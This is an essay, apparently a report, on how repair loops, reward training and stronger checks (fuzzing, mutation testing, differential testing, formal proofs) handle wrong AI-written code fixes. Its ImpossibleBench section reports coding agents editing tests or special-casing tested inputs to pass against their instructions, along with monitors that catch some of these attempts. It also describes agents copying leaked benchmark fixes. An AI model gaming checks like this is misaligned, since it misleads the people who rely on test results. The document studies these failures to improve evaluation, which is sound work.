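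Fiedler (2026) reports a similar failure outside programming in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's grading put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. The grader was far worse at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

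Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but J was so low that the 95% interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler therefore advises measuring J for each model before sharing error rates between them. This requires labeled answers from every model, which offsets some of the savings from sharing.

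## Retrying or training until the check passes

A repair loop tries again when the check rejects a fix. Each new attempt may produce a correct fix or a wrong one that the check accepts. On a mix of easy and hard bugs, allowing ten attempts instead of one can raise the share of accepted fixes that are wrong from 12% to 30% with the same check. Training a model against a check also selects for whatever passes, so the model can learn the check's errors.

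### The arithmetic of retries

Start with a single bug. As before, p is the chance that an attempt is correct, s the chance that the check accepts a correct fix, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt then passes with probability

a = ps + (1 − p)f

If the attempts are independent, the loop accepts a fix within k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − a)^k

For the loop to end with a wrong fix on attempt i, the check must reject the first i − 1 attempts and then accept a wrong one. The probability of this is (1 − a)^(i−1) × (1 − p)f. Adding it up over k attempts gives

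(1 − p)f × (1 − (1 − a)^k) / a

Dividing by the chance that the loop accepts anything gives a false discovery rate of (1 − p)f / a, which does not depend on k. More retries make the loop more likely to accept a fix, but for a given bug, an accepted fix is as likely to be wrong after a hundred attempts as after one.

Over a mix of bugs, the rate rises. Suppose that the model fixes half the bugs easily (p = 0.8) and the other half rarely (p = 0.05), and that the check accepts every correct fix (s = 1) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). On an easy bug, 82% of attempts pass and only 2.4% of the accepted fixes are wrong. On a hard bug, 14.5% of attempts pass and 66% of the accepted fixes are wrong. A single attempt mostly yields fixes for easy bugs, but with more attempts the loop eventually accepts something for the hard ones too. For 100 bugs, the expected numbers are:

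| Attempts allowed | Correct fixes accepted | Wrong fixes accepted | False discovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42.5 | 5.8 | 12% |
| 3 | 55.0 | 13.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 62.4 | 27.1 | 30% |
| No limit | 66.0 | 34.0 | 34% |

An accepted fix is therefore more likely to be wrong if it took more attempts. In this example, 12% of the fixes accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 53% of those accepted on the third and about 66% of those accepted on the tenth. Recording the attempt number would help a reviewer decide which fixes to read first.

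Whether to allow another attempt depends on how much harm a wrong fix does. The second attempt adds 9.3 correct fixes and 4.2 wrong ones, and the third adds 3.1 correct and 3.5 wrong. If a wrong fix does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the loop should stop after one.

### Measurements of repeated attempts

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument for language models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval task. They used the benchmark's own tests as the check and HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, as the reference standard.

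The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts and the hard ones remained. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. When the harm from a wrong solution was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the harm was set high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

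They also showed that a weak model can't always match a strong one by making more attempts. The chance that its accepted answer for a bug is correct never exceeds ps / a, however many attempts it makes. For many of the weaker models, the corresponding limit across all tasks was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) later tested more models and kinds of check, using public samples from 26 models and running 80,403 programs from coding contests. The gap between finding a correct answer and selecting it can be very large. On one set of math problems, at least one of a model's many answers was correct 98% of the time, but the accuracy of a majority vote among them stayed near 43%.

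Iyengar also found that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when a stronger model wrote them. On HumanEval, the share ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding of more false positives from weaker models, because they measured the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the check accepts 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the check accepts 31% of its wrong programs. The false discovery rate is then 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one.

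More attempts also change how strict a check should be. Iyengar studied an agent's patches for SWE-bench Verified, graded by a language model. With one patch per issue, discarding those that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the grader rejected correct patches and there were no others to use instead. With four or more patches to choose from, a stricter threshold worked better. By this measure, a wrong patch is no worse than no patch, so users who would be harmed by wrong patches might want the filter even for a single attempt.

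### When attempts are not independent

The formulas assume that each new attempt at a bug is independent and has the same chance of success. Using one average success rate for every bug is a more serious mistake. In Iyengar's data, Llama 3 8B solved the average math problem in 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

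Retrying with a second model helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to fail on the same problems. For one pair of models, a calculation that assumed independent failures predicted a gain of 5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6. All 175 systems that Iyengar compared failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

Feedback from the check also breaks the independence assumption, because each attempt then depends on how the last one failed. After seeing the message "expected None, got 0", the model can replace the shop's zero fix with the None fix. It can also produce the kettle fix if it changes only the case in the message.

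Feedback can therefore raise both p and f. On the hard bugs in the example, 66% of accepted fixes are wrong. That share falls to 47% if feedback doubles only p, rises to 79% if it doubles only f, and barely changes, to 64%, if it doubles both.

Feedback from failing tests helps models pass those tests. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at short Python problems and showed them the error after each failure. The share of HumanEval problems solved rose by 5 to 17 percentage points and the share of MBPP problems by 16 to 30 points. At least three quarters of the gain came in the first two repairs. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Arimbur scored the final programs with the same tests that had supplied the feedback, so we can't tell from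 these figures how many of the extra passes were false positives.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used hidden tests for the final score. The experiment covered 290 cases where a very small model had failed with all eight of its first programs. Each method then got four more attempts per case. Showing the model its failed program and facts from the failed test solved 26 cases, while showing it the program alone solved only 8. Starting over with no feedback also solved 26, so the facts from the test only offset the harm of showing the failed code.

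One reason may be that small models copy code from their prompts. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that showing them a failed program made them favor that program over the correct one. The effect reversed when the prompt kept the diagnosis and left out the code. The models in both studies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may use feedback much better.

Once the check has accepted a wrong fix, letting the agent continue seldom corrects it. In *Done, But Still Working*, between 25% and 34% of the runs that passed a test the agent chose did so with a patch that failed the hidden tests. Only 2% to 6% later produced a patch that passed them.

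### Loops with no outside check

In some loops, the model works without tests. It reviews the code, fixes whatever it considers a bug, and repeats until it reports none. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, ran such loops on 800 human-written C++ contest submissions, some correct and some not. They used hidden tests to track whether each program was correct over up to 100 rounds, but never showed the model the results.

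They measured two rates per round. The repair rate α is the chance that a wrong program becomes correct, and the damage rate β is the chance that a correct program becomes wrong. If a share c of the programs is correct, one more round improves the total only when

(1 − c)α > cβ, or equivalently c < α / (α + β)

On programs that started out correct, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had the worst result when making one edit at a time with no randomness in its output. Its repair rate was 0.041 and its damage rate was 0.424, so another round would help only if fewer than 9% of the programs were correct. The damage rate exceeded the repair rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, editing method, randomness and starting point. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewriting whole files that started out wrong, with a repair rate of 0.101 and a damage rate of 0.073.

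Many loops never settled on one version. In one, Gemini changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round, and would have kept alternating forever. Other models' replies or edits can hide the same problem, for instance when a model reports a bug and then replaces a line with an identical one. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so the result depended on when the loop stopped. A loop can detect a cycle by keeping a record of earlier versions, which the model in this experiment did not have.

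The task was unusually hard because the prompt included the program but not the contest problem, so the model had to guess what the code was supposed to do. Wang-Lin and colleagues also tested only two small models. The damage rates would probably be lower for a current model with a clear bug report.

Other studies also find that revision helps more when the model gets outside evidence. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compared two ways of revising the same first drafts, across 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks. With feedback from running the code, one round of revision improved the results in 16 combinations and left the other five unchanged. When the model relied on its own critique, revision lowered the results in 16 combinations and improved them in four.

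*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) found a similar difference for formal specifications, which describe a problem in a language that a program can check. In one set of planning problems, models reviewing their own work broke 254 specifications and fixed 159. When a conventional program located the errors first, the models broke 12 and fixed 104.

Part of the benefit of retrying comes from revising only the programs that fail the test, regardless of how well the model understands the feedback. A correct program that passes is left alone, so the model can't break it. But a test that is too strict can reject a correct fix (a false negative), and the model then gets an error message that prompts it to change code that was already right.

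Useful feedback also has to concern the actual fault. In *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026), a model revised its code for two real bugs until it settled on a wrong version. General advice made it change the code considerably without making it more correct, while specific information about the failing cases led to consistent improvement. Because the study covers only two bugs, it illustrates the effect more than it measures it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) has more cases, with 125 runs per model, and counts a defect as repaired only if the agent fixed it, not if the faulty code is merely gone. Giving agents outside findings about rule violations raised the repair rate from 26% to 69% for Anthropic's Haiku model and from 45% to 93% for its larger Fable model.

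### When a false positive earns reward

Developers also use checks to train the models that write fixes. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the average.

Suppose the task is to fix the shop's bug, and the reward is 1 if the page loads without crashing. In eight attempts, the model writes two None fixes, three zero fixes and three versions that still crash. The average reward is 5/8, and each None fix or zero fix scores 3/8 above it, so training makes both kinds more likely. If the test instead requires the answer 0, only the zero fixes get a reward, and training makes the None fix, which is correct, less likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing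 from the task.

Le and colleagues argue that every false positive in the training data teaches the model to write similar superficial patches. This is plausible, but a direct test found no detectable effect.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. Two language models looked for errors in the tests, and the researchers counted an error only if running code confirmed it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. After removing or repairing those tasks, the researchers collected 1,854 different patches that passed, of which 26% were wrong and another 37% were undecided.

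They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times per set. Training on the audited tasks instead of the original ones raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.4 percentage points and on SWE-bench Pro by 2.7. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference to either score.

These benchmarks also accept wrong patches, so they could miss a change in how many the model writes. Zhang and colleagues also ran the added tests on patches from the model trained without them. Its reward fell by about as much as that of the model trained with them, so training on the stricter tests had apparently not taught that model to avoid the mistakes they catch. However, the added tests missed three quarters of the known wrong patches, and training lasted only 80 steps, so longer training or a weaker check could still do harm.

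The gain from the audit suggests that rejecting correct work can matter as much as accepting wrong work. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same on much simpler tasks, where a model wrote the list of acceptable answers that served as the reward in another training run. The main problem was correct answers missing from the list. Compared with training on a reference list, accuracy fell by 1.9 points on a task with an exact rule and by 18.5 points on a task about synonyms, where the reference list was itself incomplete.

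### Tests that contradict the task

A model may also pass a check by doing something it was told not to do. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, for example by requiring 3 where the task implies 2. The instructions told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had broken the instructions.

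On tasks from SWE-bench with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. When the researchers instead changed one expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. On short contest problems with a single changed value, it passed 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that handled the tested inputs as special cases.

These rates are for models released in 2025 working on impossible tasks. They should be much lower on ordinary bugs, where a correct fix can pass. Rates for newer models could be higher or lower. More capable models generally broke the rules more often, but the newer Claude models did so less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The memorized "compiler" in SpecBench shows that the problem still existed in 2026.

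A repair loop can run into the same situation by accident, when a test is out of date or its author misread the bug report. An agent that follows the rules then fails every attempt, and any fix the loop accepts is wrong. If the agent breaks the rules in 5% of its attempts, independently each time, the loop has a 40% chance of accepting such a fix within ten attempts. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones.

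When agents could end the task by asking for a human, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

### Finding the answer instead of working it out

An agent working on an old bug may be able to find the maintainers' fix. Le and colleagues saw several runs in which an agent searched the web for the issue number and copied the fix it found. They describe two other ways the fix can leak. The copy of the project may include its later history, with the commit that fixed the bug. The evaluation software may also store details of the fix in files next to the code, where an agent with overly broad permissions can read them.

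Developers routinely search a project's history, and an agent that does so has broken no rule unless its instructions forbid it. The fault lies in a test environment that includes commits made after the task's starting point. Outside a benchmark, finding an existing fix is often the best thing an agent can do.

Copying published fixes makes an agent look better at solving new bugs than it is, because new bugs have no published fix to copy. It does not make the accepted fixes in the benchmark any worse, since a copied fix is usually correct. Suppose an agent gets 60% of a benchmark's fixes right but copied a third of those, and the check accepts every correct fix and 20% of wrong ones. On the benchmark, 12% of the accepted fixes would be wrong. On new bugs of the same difficulty, the agent would get only 40% right, and 23% of the accepted fixes would be wrong.

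### Why a wrong fix passed

A wrong fix that passes may be an honest mistake, a shortcut that the check allowed, or deliberate gaming, which here means that the model knowingly broke an instruction in order to pass. All three count as passes in a score, but they need different remedies.

| Cause | Example in the shop | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest mistake | The model thinks that an unrated product should have a rating of 0 | A clearer bug report, or a test with the right answer |
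| Shortcut | The model handles only the kettle, because the check tries nothing else | More inputs, including some that the model has not seen |
| Deliberate gaming | The model rewrites the test after being told to leave it alone | Tests that the model cannot edit, and a way to report a bad test |

The code alone often doesn't show whether a bad fix was an honest mistake, a shortcut or deliberate gaming. A model might write the kettle fix because it misread the report as being about one product, or because it saw that the test covered only that product. Repeating the task under different conditions gives better evidence. An honest mistake should still occur after most such changes, while shortcuts and deliberate gaming should become rarer when the opportunity for them is removed.

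Zhong and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind. When the tests were hidden, agents passed almost none of the impossible tasks, but they also solved fewer of the ordinary ones. Making the tests read-only kept the score on ordinary tasks high and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code aimed at particular tests.

Prompt wording mattered even more on the contest problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 passed 92% of them under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop if a test was wrong. Much of what looked like deliberate gaming was therefore probably an attempt to follow unclear instructions. That explanation fits the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests less well, because GPT-5 still passed 54% of them under similarly strict instructions.

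A language model can also monitor the agent by reading the record of its work. On the contest problems, these monitors caught 86% to 89% of the attempts that broke the rules, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many more files and steps.

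## Stronger automatic checks and what each one adds

Stronger checks can catch many of the wrong fixes that a rerun or an ordinary test suite accepts. Most of these checks also reject a larger number of correct fixes, and none can determine what the program should do if nobody has specified it.

### Many generated inputs

The simplest improvement is to run the repaired program on more inputs. EvalPlus, a 2023 method, did this for small Python benchmark tasks that each had only a handful of test inputs. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, describe its two stages. A language model writes some typical inputs, and a program then varies them while keeping their types, for instance by changing a number or shuffling a list. A reference solution supplies the correct outputs.

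The extra inputs still make a difference with newer models. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 programs for HumanEval tasks. The original tests accepted 1,519 of them, but only 1,270 passed HumanEval+, the larger set from EvalPlus, so at least 16% of the accepted programs failed the stronger tests. (The model wrote them in another language and a compiler translated them into Python, which may have caused some of the failures.)

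Adding tests never increases the number of wrong programs that pass, but it can cause correct programs to fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added generated tests to 257 programming problems, and the false-positive rate fell for 120 of them. The paper suggests using the pattern of rejections to find bad tests. If several tests reject the same group of similar solutions, those solutions probably share a fault. If a single test rejects many solutions known to be good, the test is more likely to be ambiguous, too slow or outside the task.

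Fuzzing can supply far more inputs. According to *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), the modern fuzzer AFL++ starts from a few sample inputs, including empty, malformed and very long ones, and changes them at random. It tracks which parts of the program each input reaches and uses this to choose which inputs to change further. Fuzzing campaigns commonly run for days or weeks, which is too long for a repair loop to spend on every attempt. Short runs are useful too, since the ten-minute runs by Shen and colleagues exposed many incomplete security patches.

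A fuzzer has no expected answers, so on its own it finds little besides crashes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes property-based testing as replacing examples with rules that must hold for every generated input. If buyers can give one to five stars, one rule is that the function returns either `None` or a number from 1 to 5. The zero fix breaks this rule on the first unrated product, even though the check has no expected answer for that product.

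Metamorphic testing is for programs whose exact correct outputs nobody knows. It compares the program's results for related inputs. For example, entering every rating twice should leave the average unchanged. The zero fix passes this test because it returns zero both times. Such rules take little computation to check, but someone has to think of the right one.

### Comparing the repaired program with the old one

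A buggy program usually does most things right, so it can supply the expected answers for inputs that the bug does not affect. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses this to check security patches. The tool runs the old and patched programs on inputs that don't crash the old one, records the values that the affected function writes to its variables, and flags the patch if the values differ.

One of their examples comes from OpenSC, software for smart cards. A function that creates files turned a name into a number and used it as a position in an array without checking that it was in range. A wrong patch rejects every name that converts successfully, so the function can no longer create the files. The patch stops the exploit and passes the existing tests, but running the old and new programs on any valid name exposes the error, because only the old one creates the file.

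Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 385 patches that stopped the original exploit. Of these, 134 were the developers' patches or equivalent to them. The other 251 were wrong, and the researchers had made them by putting small errors into the developers' patches. Running generated inputs and looking only for crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the two programs caught 64%. The choice of inputs mattered a great deal:

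| Source of the inputs | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic changes to the exploit input | 90% | 6% |
| A model that sees the code and crash report | 54% | 16% |
| A model that looks for a difference in this particular patch | 36% | 18% |
| The same inputs, shared among all the patches | 29% | 30% |

With the third kind of input, the share of wrong patches falls from 65% before the check to 45% among the patches it accepts. Real mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than these artificial mistakes.

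Many of the false alarms come from changes that the developers intended. In another OpenSC fix, the old program ignored an error code and carried on, while the developers' patch stops and reports the error. Comparing the two versions doesn't show whether such a difference is an improvement. *Testora* (2025) has a language model judge this from the developers' description of the change. *DiffTestGen* (2026) applied the same kind of judge to 70 pull requests in which it had found differences. Most of the differences were intended, and five were regressions, two of which the developers had already fixed.

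This check finds damage to working features, but it gives no evidence that the bug is gone. All three of the shop's fixes pass because they behave exactly like the old function on every product that has ratings.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks a program's tests by planting small faults in the program, one at a time, and running the tests on each faulty version, called a mutant. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails. A mutant that survives, because every test passes, may reveal a gap in the tests. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants killed.

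Here is the None fix in three lines, with the ratings passed in directly:

```python
def average(ratings):
    if len(ratings) == 0: return None
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Suppose there are two tests. One requires `None` for an empty list, and the other requires 4.5 for the ratings 5 and 4.

| Planted fault | Result for an empty list | Result for 5 and 4 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
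| `None` becomes `0` | 0 | 4.5 | Killed |
| `/` becomes `*` | `None` | 18 | Killed |
| `== 0` becomes `<= 1` | `None` | 4.5 | Survives |
| `== 0` becomes `< 1` | `None` | 4.5 | Survives |

The third mutant treats a product with one rating as unrated. It survives, which shows that the tests need a product with exactly one rating. The fourth behaves just like the original because a list can't have a negative length, so no test can kill it. The score is therefore 2 out of 4 and can't rise above 3 out of 4. If the tests checked only for a crash, all four mutants would survive, including the first, which is the zero fix.

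Mutation testing treats the current program as correct. If a model has written the zero fix and a test that expects 0, then changing `0` to `None` produces a mutant that the test kills, and the score goes up because the test rejected the right answer. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) points out that mutation testing also leaves out any test that exposes a bug already in the code, because every test must pass before it starts. The study covered more than 100,000 model-written tests and found mutation scores informative for comparing models when the code was free of bugs, but not applicable when it might contain one.

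High mutation and coverage scores also don't guarantee that a test suite's expected values are right. Hamidi and colleagues had a model replace the expected values in suites built to meet mutation and coverage targets, but the suites still caught at most about 30% of the faults.

Mutants are probably more useful for writing tests than for scoring them. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a proposed code change and lists ways it could go wrong. The system plants those faults in the old code as mutants, writes tests that catch them, and runs the tests on the actual change. For 7.9% of changes, it found a test that passed on the old code and failed on the new, compared with 4.0% for a simpler method that only looked for tests that distinguished the two versions.

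Here too, a failure may result from an intended change. The researchers filtered the failures automatically and took 41 of them to engineers, who confirmed 8 as real bugs, including 4 that would have caused serious failures in production. Dismissing a false alarm took an engineer a few minutes, so the system was worth having at Meta. A loop that rejected every flagged change would have been wrong about four times out of five.

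### Disagreement between independent programs

A loop can also ask for several programs and compare what they do. If two of them give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong. Let E be the chance that a program gives a wrong output on a random input, and D the chance that two independently written programs give different outputs. The chance that at least one of the two is wrong is at most 2E, so

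D ≤ 2E, or equivalently E ≥ D/2

If the programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the average error rate is at least 5%. No oracle is needed to calculate this.

Valentin and colleagues tried the method with 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, using ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Among tasks where any program gave a wrong output, the programs disagreed on 66% in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP. These figures are shares of tasks, although Valentin and colleagues describe the result as identifying about two thirds of incorrect programs. A disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong.

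Most of the cost comes from writing the extra programs. For the 426 MBPP tasks, GPT-4o's detection rate was 40% with two programs per task ($1.76 in total), 72% with ten ($8.81) and 81% with fifty ($43.95). Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the detection rate only from 68% to 74%.

Agreement between programs is much weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that something is wrong. On MBPP, the average error rate was 30% across all tasks and 19% on those where the programs never disagreed. If every program the model writes for the shop returns 0 for an unrated product, the check flags nothing, even if 0 is wrong. The paper's guarantee of no false alarms also holds only if each input has a single right output. If the task is to return any one of the cheapest products, two correct programs may return different ones and cause a false alarm.

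As with retries, using different models does not eliminate shared mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. The new study ran 48 programs, written in three programming languages by coding agents from several companies, on a million inputs each. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the roughly 115 expected if their errors had been independent. Most of the shared faults came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

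Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while groups of three that took the majority answer failed on an average of 131. About two thirds of the groups had no failures. These programs had already passed 200 random tests, so they were nearly correct before voting.

Comparing several versions of a program can help locate an error. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a C software package rewritten in seven languages. A fuzzer compared each new version with the original. When only some of them differed from the original, the new code was wrong. When all seven matched one another but differed from the original, the fault was in the C code, which had been reading freed memory or overflowing integers.

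### An agent that attacks the patch

For security flaws, a second agent can look for a way around the patch. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, present such a system, which works like this:

1. An attacking agent reads a description of the flaw and writes an exploit that works on the old program.
2. A patching agent changes the program until the exploit fails and the regression checks pass.
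3. The attacking agent tries to write a different exploit for the same flaw that works on the patched program.
4. If it succeeds, the patching agent has to block the new exploit as well, and the loop returns to step 3.
5. After four rounds, or when the attacking agent finds nothing more, the system reruns all the exploits and the regression checks.

Ordinary software, rather than the agents themselves, checks whether each agent has succeeded. It runs each exploit and records that the exploit worked, that the program blocked it, or that the run was inconclusive. Recording inconclusive runs separately keeps a timeout or a broken build from counting as a successful patch. The software also undoes any change the patching agent makes to the exploits or the attacking agent makes to the program.

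An old flaw in the Java library plexus-utils shows what the attacking agent is for. The library unpacks archives into a chosen folder, but a file named `../escape.txt` could land outside it. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. This blocked the reported attack, but if the folder was `/tmp/x/target`, the path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` still passed because it begins with the same characters. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by including the slash after the folder's name in the comparison.

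Iranmanesh and colleagues ran the system on 101 known flaws, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both agents. In 41 of the runs, the attacking agent broke a patch that had already stopped the first exploit. With three other models, this happened in 31% to 47% of runs. Eight patches reached the fourth round, and the agent still broke four of them. The agent's failure to break a patch is therefore limited evidence that the patch is complete.

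The researchers then tested the final patches with handwritten exploits that neither agent had seen. They compared them with patches that the same model had written in one pass, without an exploit:

| | One pass | P2Patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploits blocked, of those the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Exploits blocked, of those the official fix leaves open | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Average cost per flaw | $0.45 | $2.09 |

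The percentages are averages per flaw. In the first row, the two methods scored the same on 81 of the 101 flaws, P2Patch scored higher on 17, and the single pass scored higher on 3.

The attacking agent looks only for remaining security holes, so another check has to catch patches that break features. In this study, two people also reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks. They rejected 1 of 99 patches by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 of 92 by GPT-5.6-luna.

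### Formal verification

Formal verification proves that a program meets a written specification for every allowed input. A specification usually has a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the result. A program called a verifier checks the proof.

The proof can hold for a useless program if the specification leaves something out. Here is a sorting function in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier:

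```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition. It requires every number in the result to be no larger than the ones after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no numbers in the wrong order, so the proof goes through. Requiring the result to have the same length wouldn't be enough, because a list of zeros would pass. The missing condition is that the result contains the same numbers, each as many times as before:

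```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With this line added, the verifier rejects the program.

Model-written specifications often have such gaps, and some are missing altogether. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny programs. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The verifier had shown, for instance, that these programs always finish, but not that they compute the right thing. Much of this is due to the earlier system's prompt, whose example had no postcondition either.

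Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 14.8% did on another. A weak specification is one likely cause, though errors in translation or in the tests could also be responsible. Only 52% of attempts on the first set and 22% on the second produced a fully verified program.

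A specification can be too weak and too strict at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a model-written specification for a function that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. Its postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. Its precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. The verifier accepts this specification, and would also accept one that requires nothing.

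One remedy is to test the specification as well as the program. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several postconditions for the same code. The code verified against all of them, but test cases showed which ones were too weak or too strong. Vempaty and colleagues took 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and hidden tests, and checked whether their specifications allowed right results and ruled out wrong ones. Only 41% passed. These checks also need thorough tests. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), 9.6% of the postconditions by Claude 3.7 that had passed handwritten tests failed once generated tests were added, although the handwritten tests exercised every branch of the code.

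In repair, the specification may repeat the fix's mistake, as a model-written test can. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in a Java library that reads numbers from text. The right fix returns a whole-number type when the text has no decimal point. The model's fix always returns a floating-point number, and its specification requires only that the value match the text read as a floating-point number. The tests try only 4.5, so they don't reveal the mistake, and neither would a proof that the fix meets the specification.

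In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, Saxe (2026) argues that better models will not remove this problem, because specifications never cover everything people want. Suppose a hospital allows only doctors to see certain records, but its software also lets nurse practitioners see them. If nobody has written the rule down, nothing in the code shows that this is a bug. A proof also depends on its assumptions. Saxe imagines a function that has been proved harmless as long as its input is safe, in a program that gives it downloads from trusted websites. If an attacker takes over one of those websites, the proof is still valid but no longer applies, because the input may not be safe.

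I find this a convincing argument against treating a proof as a guarantee of correctness, but a weaker one against using proofs for narrower claims. As Saxe notes, memory errors are bugs whatever the software is for, so proving that code has none requires little knowledge of what people want from it.

### Combining checks

If a loop requires a fix to pass two checks, the combined false-positive rate is

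false-positive rate of the first × share of the wrong fixes it accepts that the second also accepts

Two checks that each accept 20% of wrong fixes accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% together, but only if their errors are independent. Requiring both also rejects more correct fixes. Suppose each check accepts 90% of correct fixes, their errors on correct fixes are independent, and half of all fixes are correct:

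| | Wrong fixes accepted | Correct fixes accepted | False discovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Both, independent errors on wrong fixes | 4% | 81% | 5% |
| Both, the second catches half of what the first missed | 10% | 81% | 11% |
| Both, same errors on wrong fixes | 20% | 81% | 20% |

In the last row, the second check makes things slightly worse. It catches no additional wrong fixes but still rejects some correct ones.

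In Sarker and Lahiri's experiment, sharing the inputs among all the patches, which amounts to adding more checks of the same kind, caught more wrong patches but rejected many more correct ones. The false discovery rate barely changed, falling from about 45% to 44%.

Adding a check with a different weakness is therefore better, even if that check is not very accurate by itself. A search for crashes on more products catches the kettle fix, and a rule about the range of ratings catches the zero fix. Real checks can complement each other in the same way. On SWE-bench patches, the developers' full test suites exposed errors that PatchDiff had missed.

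If a fix has to pass every check, running the cheap ones first saves money without changing which fixes get through. A loop can build the program and run the tests in minutes, then spend time on fuzzing or money on an attacking agent only for the fixes that pass.

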